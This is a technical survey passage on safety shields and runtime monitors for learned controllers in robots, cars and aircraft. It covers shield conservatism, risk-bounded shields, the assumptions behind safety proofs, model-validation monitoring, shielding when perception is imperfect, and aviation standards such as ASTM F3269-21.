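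A conservative shield can keep a controller from learning the best safe behavior. In a small example, a robot earns 20 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 point per step. A narrow corridor takes 4 steps, for a total of 16 points, and a detour takes 10 steps, for a total of 10. Both routes are safe, but the shield blocks the corridor because it cannot prove the corridor is safe. However long the robot trains, it can earn at most 10 points. If the shield could not prove the detour safe either, the robot could never reach its goal. This happened to Feng and colleagues' river-crossing robot when its shield used fixed bounds. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that errors in an approximate shield can likewise rule out the best safe actions.

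Proving the corridor safe after training would not immediately help, because the robot has learned to take the detour and has no experience of the corridor. Engineers therefore gain most from a larger safe region if they prove it safe before training, or continue training after the proof.

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated car that had to drive to a goal among pillars or circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. The car's sensors supply more than 40 numbers, which is too many to calculate a perfect filter, so the team trained a neural network to estimate which states are safe, along with a backup controller. One filter relied on the network's estimate, and the other simulated the backup controller to check whether it could stop the car safely.

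The filter that simulated the backup prevented every violation in five training runs per task. The filter that relied on the network allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. Both filtered controllers eventually earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. In the circling task, the controller with the simulating filter earned clearly the most. A filter can only remove options, so this controller must have earned more because it learned more effectively.

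These results show that an imperfect filter can work well, but they are a mild test of how much conservatism reduces performance. The circle lies inside the wall, and the shortest path to the goal often avoids the pillars, so a somewhat cautious filter would rule out little useful behavior.

Shields often speed up learning because the controller spends no time on dangerous behaviour. Könighofer and colleagues trained a delivery drone that had to avoid a second drone. It eventually earned a similar reward with or without a shield, but it learned in a fraction of the time with one. In a similar task in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield never learned to escape an adversary, while the shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can also slow learning, because visiting unsafe states can help an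 agent generalize.

### Shields that allow a small risk

Engineers can give the controller more freedom by accepting some risk instead of proving more commands safe. Könighofer and colleagues define a shield that calculates, for each action, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if this probability is at most ε.

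The horizon h has to be finite, because even a tiny risk at every step makes an accident almost certain over unlimited time. A shield that had to limit the total risk over unlimited time would be nearly as conservative as one that allows no risk.

The limit applies to each decision separately, so the total risk can exceed it. In one of Könighofer and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses four times between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of leading to a bad state. Under a 10% limit on the total risk, the agent could take the risky action only once. But the shield evaluates each choice as if the agent will act safely afterwards, so it allows the risky action every time. An agent that takes it four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% chance of reaching a bad state.

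A stricter shield would count the risks the agent has already taken, as Feng and colleagues' safety budget does for measurements. Könighofer and colleagues object that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they forbid actions because of earlier risks that did no harm.

In a demonstration with wind, the drone learned faster with a limit of 3 or 5% than without a shield or with a limit of zero. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes a test near lava in which the limit (1% or 0.1%) determined how far away the agent had to stay.

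Engineers can also vary the limit during training. Könighofer and colleagues suggest tightening it when new behaviour takes the agent close to danger, and relaxing it as the agent becomes more competent. However, a shield that keeps changing no longer meets their condition for convergence.

### What happens when the shield is removed

An agent trained behind a shield is not necessarily safe once the shield is removed. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a game between two competing snakes. The agent earned 10 points for eating an apple and 100 for winning, and lost 100 for losing. These rewards encouraged it to play recklessly, trying to win by cutting off the other snake.

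Each trained agent then played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. With the shield, all the agents did about equally well. Without it, the agent that had trained without a shield did better than every agent that had trained with one, even those that had lost 100 points for every blocked action, as much as for losing a game.

A likely reason is that the shielded agents had rarely experienced the consequences of a dangerous move. One game can't show how common this is, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also warn that a controller may come to depend on its filter.

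Gradually fading out the shield can reduce this dependence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found that agents whose shield was switched off suddenly had relied on it too heavily. It instead applies the shield with a probability that falls over time, so the agent increasingly experiences the results of its own mistakes. At a probability of 90%, one in ten unsafe actions goes ahead, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a machine that can do damage.

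Engineers can also use the interventions to correct the controller. Phan and colleagues' neural Simplex architecture (2019) retrains the network during operation, after the network proposes an unsafe command and the backup takes over. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) proposed using data from the safety controller to reduce takeovers while changing the trained policy as little as possible. Unlike fading out the shield, neither approach requires the plant to carry out unsafe commands.

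More recent work treats such corrections as routine maintenance. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026), engineers can set minimum standards for the shielded controller on measures such as its success rate and intervention rate. If the controller falls short, they fine-tune it, retrain it from scratch or design a new network. A separate check establishes whether the shield's assumptions still hold, so safety does not depend on whether the retraining works.

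### Why a low intervention rate is not a proof

A shield that rarely intervenes can still be necessary. With a control cycle of 50 ms, an intervention rate of 0.1% means 72 interventions per hour. Some of these may be needless, but a single necessary one could have prevented an accident. The rates of 0.00 that Krasowski and colleagues report for some controllers are rounded, so the shield could still have intervened in up to one of every 200 steps.

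A long run without any intervention is better evidence, but it also has limits. If the shield does not intervene in n independent steps, engineers can be 95% confident that the true intervention rate is below about 3/n per step. After a million steps (almost 14 hours of operation), the true rate could still be one intervention every 4.6 hours. In practice the evidence is weaker, because consecutive steps are nearly identical and therefore not independent.

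The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, but Bastani's cart controller became unsafe just from running longer. Removing the shield changes the conditions too. A single correction may keep the plant in states that the controller's training covered well. Without that correction, the plant can drift into states that the training did not cover, where the controller makes further mistakes.

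If training with a shield teaches the controller to propose fewer unsafe commands, it can make the controller's own commands easier to prove safe. Engineers can then use the intervention rate to help choose which controllers to verify first.

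## What happens to the guarantee when the model is wrong or the system changes?

A safety proof is about a model of the machine. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that the proof applies to the real machine only as far as the model is adequate, and therefore recommends checking the model during operation. If the brakes wear out, a stored proof is still mathematically correct, but its model no longer describes the car, and the shield keeps using the proof until somebody withdraws it.

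### Five assumptions behind the guarantees

Each assumption can fail for the car from the earlier examples. The car is moving at 11 m/s, 12.75 m from the wall, and the shield has allowed this because the car needs only 12.1 m to stop.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The dynamics and the limits on disturbances are correct | Worn brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² instead of 5 | The car needs 13.4 m to stop |
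| The measured state is accurate | The sensor overestimates the distance by 1 m | The car has only 11.75 m left |
| The safety requirement is complete | A trailer sticks out 1 m from the wall | The car stops before the wall but hits the trailer |
| Commands take effect on time | The brakes respond 0.1 s late | The car covers 1.1 m before it starts to slow down |
| The verification software is sound | A bug makes it accept a distance of 12 m | The shield lets the car go where it can no longer stop |

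If a sensor is inaccurate, the stored proof is still true, but the shield applies it to the wrong state. The proof also remains true when the trailer is attached, but it does not apply to that system. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a machine out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

Storing proofs makes software errors more serious than they are in a one-off check, where a bug affects one decision. A wrongly accepted box stays in the known region, and the shield relies on it every time the car returns there.

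One fault can also defeat the shield and the backup together. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared failures in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission to act and the fallback. If the car's brakes are worn, for example, the shield allows too high a speed and the backup then brakes too weakly.

### Why a larger region leaves less slack

A cautious shield often protects against errors that nobody planned for. Suppose a proof assumes that the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², and the learned controller holds a car at 10 m/s as it approaches a wall. A shield that tests only the state, and so allows for the worst command, takes over between 21.9 and 16.9 m from the wall, while one that tests the actual command takes over between 17.5 and 12.5 m, depending on when each last checked.

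Both shields are correct if the braking assumption holds. If the brakes deliver only 3.5 m/s², the car needs 14.3 m to stop. The cautious shield still stops it in time, but the more permissive one can let it hit the wall at up to 3.5 m/s. The better proof makes the same assumptions, but it removed slack that happened to cover this error.

That slack was never reliable, because the car could have hit the wall even with the cautious shield if the learned controller had accelerated at 3 m/s² just before the takeover. Jäger and colleagues may have seen a similar loss of slack on their physical robot, which at one setting stayed within its limit with either backup alone but exceeded it with both.

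Engineers can replace accidental slack with a deliberate margin. Let e_d and e_v be the largest errors in distance and speed, τ the longest delay and b_low the weakest braking. If the speed stays constant during the delay, the car is safe when

(v + e_v)τ + (v + e_v)² / (2b_low) ≤ d − e_d,

where d and v are the measured values. With errors of 0.5 m and 0.2 m/s, a delay of 0.1 s and braking of 4.5 m/s², a car measured at 11 m/s must be almost 15.6 m from the wall, compared with 12.1 m without margins.

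The margin brings back some of the conservatism that the better proof removed, but the engineers now know which errors it covers. Stolz and colleagues point out that the bounds on these errors must be tight to keep the shield from becoming overly cautious, so they cannot also cover large changes to the machine.

### Checking the model during operation

ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2016, turns a verified model into a monitor that tests whether the machine still behaves like the model. The monitor compares successive measurements and checks whether the model could have produced the change between them. Engineers derive the test before operation, using a proof that reduces it to arithmetic the machine can calculate quickly.

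Suppose that in the model, full braking slows the car by 4 to 6 m/s². A car that starts braking at 10 m/s must then be moving at 7 to 8 m/s half a second later. If its speed is 8.3 m/s, the brakes delivered only 3.4 m/s², so the proof no longer applies.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, distinguish two kinds of violation. If the controller proposes a command that the model does not permit, the monitor can reject it before it reaches the plant. They prove that a suitable fallback command then keeps the plant in its invariant region. If the plant departs from the model, the monitor can detect this only from the physical effects. Their second theorem shows that the plant would have stayed in the region if the fallback had acted when the violation began.

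The monitor detects a departure from the model only after it has happened, so the fallback starts later than the theorem assumes. The theorem also assumes that the plant follows the model once the fallback acts, which is doubtful if, for example, the fallback depends on brakes that have just failed. The monitor therefore needs a margin that covers at least one control cycle in which the plant departs from the model, and preferably a fallback that does not depend on the failed part.

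Sensor errors make departures from the model harder to detect. Mitsch and Platzer extend the method to check whether any true values within the sensors' tolerances could fit the model. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.2 m/s, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 0.4 m/s. To avoid false alarms, the car's monitor must accept a measured drop of 1.6 m/s instead of 2 m/s. The true drop could be as small as 1.2 m/s, so brakes that deliver only 2.4 m/s² might pass. Comparing readings 2 s apart would detect any braking below 3.6 m/s², but by then the car should have almost stopped.

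A monitor also tests only the behaviour that occurs so, like bounds measured in everyday driving, it needs occasional tests at full braking.

The method does not depend on how the controller works. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies it to a car whose controller chooses the velocity directly. The monitor checks that the controller's decision leaves the measured position p unchanged and resets the clock, and that

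p + Tv⁺ > 0,

where v⁺ is the chosen velocity and T is a time interval. The last condition keeps the car on the safe side of position zero for that interval.

### When the shield does not know the state

Cameras can produce errors that a fixed margin does not describe well. For example, a network may estimate an aircraft's position correctly most of the time but occasionally place it on the wrong side of the taxiway. A shield designed to allow for any error may find no action that is safe in every case.

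Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, make the network output a set of possible states instead of a single state. They use labelled images to choose sets that contain the true state with a given probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

The 95% probability is valid only if the labelled images represent the situations the aircraft will meet. The controller and the shield influence those situations by steering, so the probability may not hold even if the camera and the weather stay the same.

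*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating the network's error rates separately for each true state. The error rate in a state does not depend on how often the aircraft visits it. The shield uses all readings and actions so far to calculate a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state. Because the error rates come from limited data, the shield uses a range for each rate and obtains a range of beliefs.

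In their two-state example, the probability of state 1 is between 40 and 60% before a new reading. This reading occurs 70 to 90% of the time in state 1 and 20 to 40% of the time in state 2. The lowest probability of state 1 afterwards is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%,

and the highest is about 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it when the engineers require a probability of 50%, but not when they require 60%.

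Scarbro and Mangal tested shields on four small models, with 200 simulated runs per setting. The table shows two of the models, using the setting at which each shield had the fewest failures. In TaxiNet, an aircraft uses a camera to follow a taxiway. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid of 49 cells but can receive only three different readings. "Stuck" means the shield allowed no action.

| What the shield uses | TaxiNet: failed | TaxiNet: stuck | Obstacle: failed | Obstacle: stuck |
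|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| All readings, single estimate of each error rate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| All readings, range for each error rate | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

Given the true state, the underlying shields would have allowed only actions that keep these models safe, so the failures came from errors in perception alone. Using ranges instead of single estimates reduced failures, but a quarter of the TaxiNet runs still failed.

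In TaxiNet, a shield that tracks which states are possible but not how probable they are found no safe way to start. But in a model of a cart balancing a pole, the readings almost identified the state, and about 97 to 99% of runs finished safely with every shield.

The formal guarantee weakens with every step. If each allowed action has at least a 95% chance of being safe, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In TaxiNet, 66% of runs avoided failure at this setting. The guarantee also requires the true error rates to lie within the estimated ranges. More data narrow the ranges, but fog can push the true rates outside them.

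The calculation with ranges was two to five orders of magnitude slower than the simpler methods and was impractical for the two larger models, which had 82 and 344 states. A version that samples possible beliefs needs less computation and handled all four models, but it can miss the worst belief and has not been proven sound.

When the shield on a real aircraft gets stuck, the aircraft still has to do something. Scarbro and colleagues suggest ending autonomous control or treating the condition as an early warning. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the least risky action available. The original guarantee doesn't cover any of these responses unless someone proves that it holds for the states in which the shield can get stuck.

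### Linking the shield to the engineering models

Some changes are known in advance, for example when engineers fit weaker brakes or add a battery, but they may update the design documents and forget the shield. Stolz and colleagues connect the shield and the learned controller to the machine's other engineering models, so that a change in one triggers a check of the rest.

The shield's description consists of the available commands, the equations of motion and the set of safe states. The shield is consistent if these agree with every other model. If the mass changes, a formula gives new values for the shield. The learned controller has no such formula, so it needs the minimum standards and retraining described earlier.

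Stolz and colleagues tested this on a simulated unicycle, a simple vehicle with a position, a speed and a heading. It had to reach a goal among ten circular obstacles. The start, the goal and the obstacles changed at random for each run. For every obstacle, the shield required

distance to the obstacle's edge − m·v_app² / (2F_b) ≥ 0,

where m is the mass, F_b is the maximum braking force and v_app is the speed towards the obstacle. This is the rule for the car and the wall, with F_b/m as the deceleration. The shield replaced unsafe commands with the closest ones that also limited how quickly the spare distance could shrink.

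The team trained five neural networks with this shield in place, each for two million steps, on a unicycle with a mass of 1 and maximum braking and accelerating forces of 2. They then varied each maximum force between 0.5 and 3.5 and the mass between 0.4 and 1.6. The unicycle needs four times the original stopping distance at the lowest braking force and 1.6 times that distance at the highest mass.

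For each setting, the team compared four responses: leaving the shield unchanged, updating only the shield, updating the shield and fine-tuning the controller for 200,000 steps, and updating the shield and retraining the controller from scratch. Each controller completed 100 runs per setting.

| Change | Collisions with the old shield | Result after updating the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker brakes | Yes | No collisions, but more interventions |
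| Stronger brakes | Few if any | No collisions, and the unicycle reached the goal more often |
| Higher mass | Yes | No collisions |
| Lower mass | Few if any | No collisions; more interventions, with similar or better goal reaching |
| Stronger acceleration | Few if any | No collisions; slightly lower performance until the team fine-tuned or retrained the controller |

Updating the shield was enough to restore safety in every setting. Fine-tuning and retraining improved the reward and the goal-reaching rate when the unicycle could accelerate harder, but otherwise made little difference. Stolz and colleagues think the effect was small partly because the task was simple, and they expect retraining to matter more for machines that operate closer to their limits.

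The intervention rate was a poor signal of when to retrain, because it sometimes rose while performance stayed the same or improved. The median reward identified most of the settings where performance had fallen. Since a controller can earn reward in unintended ways, the team recommends combining the median reward with measures specific to the task, such as how often the machine reaches its goal.

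The experiment is strong evidence that an outdated shield is dangerous and that correct new values fix it. It is weaker evidence about wear, because the simulation had no noise and gave the shield the exact new mass and forces. On a real machine, the consistency check compares the shield with the engineering models, so if nobody measures the worn brakes, the models can all be consistent and still be wrong. The method needs a monitor such as ModelPlex, or regular inspections, to detect such changes.

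The repair was also unusually easy because the team only had to insert new numbers into a formula, much as shields that adapt to measured parameters do. A region built from stored reachability proofs could take hours to recalculate for a new mass.

### Which proofs to discard

Not every change invalidates every proof. The following table applies the distinction between the backup and the learned controller to some common changes.

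| Change | Proofs about the backup | Proofs about the learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker brakes or a heavier load | Discard unless their assumptions cover the new values | Discard unless their assumptions cover the new values |
| Retrained learned controller | Keep | Discard |
| New backup controller | Discard | Keep, unless they end with a handover to the old backup |
| New obstacle | Discard those whose reachable sets touch it | Discard those whose reachable sets touch it |
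| Larger sensor errors | Keep, but add a margin before using them | Discard unless they allowed for such errors |

If engineers retrain the controller after a change, as in the unicycle study, they have to switch the shield back on wherever a proof about the old network had let them switch it off.

Other tests depend on the limits of the learned controller's commands. If a new engine raises the car's maximum acceleration from 3 to 4 m/s², the minimum distance for skipping the command check at 10 m/s rises from 18.6 to 19.9 m, even though every proof about the braking backup is still true.

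An improvement can also invalidate a proof. A car with stronger brakes always stops sooner on a straight road, so the old region remains safe. On the racetrack, however, a backup controller that stops the car sooner might leave it on the curb, where it is allowed to stay only briefly. Engineers can keep old proofs after an improvement only if they have shown that the improvement cannot make any state less safe.

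Proofs made on demand also depend on each other, because many show only that the backup reaches a region that has already been proved safe. If engineers remove that region, they must also remove every box whose proof leads into it, and then every box that relied on those. To avoid discarding everything, the software has to store each proof's assumptions and the earlier proofs it used. It can then keep a proof that holds for any braking between 4 and 6 m/s² when wear reduces braking from 5 to 4.2 m/s².

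If the safe region shrinks while the car is moving, the car can end up outside it. Withdrawing proofs is therefore safer when the car is stopped, provided that staying stopped is still safe. If a monitor detects a fault while the car is moving, the backup should take over immediately, although it is no longer guaranteed to succeed.

### What aviation standards require

Several of these concerns are now requirements in aviation. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published in 2021 by the international standards organization ASTM, describes a Simplex-like design for drones that contain software without conventional assurance, such as a neural network. The design adds an input manager to the usual monitor, switch and backup.

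The input manager must check all data for consistency, for example by comparing independent measurements with a known model of how the aircraft moves, and report the accuracy and delay of the data it passes on. The backup may use only data that have passed these checks, which reduces the risk that one faulty sensor gives bad data to both the learned controller and the backup.

The standard defines coverage as the situations in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some backup can keep the aircraft safe:

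coverage = (all situations covered by backups) ∩ (all situations covered by monitors).

Designers must calculate this coverage and ensure that the system operates only within it. Adding a backup for strong crosswinds does not enlarge the coverage if no monitor can detect a fault in those conditions.

ASTM also requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, to prevent harmful jolts when control switches, and to detect failures in the safety components. It recommends safety margins, an acceptable false-alarm rate and measures against chattering, and warns against using a shield to compensate for a badly designed controller.

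The standard allows engineers to upgrade the learned controller after certification with few changes to the approval, which is consistent with proofs about the backup remaining valid after retraining. Proof-on-demand fits the standard less easily because limits may change in flight, while the standard describes coverage in terms of situations that designers can assure at design time. Designers would probably have to assure both the backup and the program that produces the proofs to the level required by the aircraft's safety assessment.

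European guidance is broader. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue of its concept paper, which would extend earlier guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic.

In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence in proportion to the safety risk and to how much the operation relies on the AI. The evidence should cover the conditions of use, the data, the expected performance, human oversight, monitoring in service and the management of changes. For a shielded aircraft, a proof about the backup would supply only part of this evidence. The operator would also need to show how it detects that the aircraft no longer matches the model, and who then withdraws the proof.
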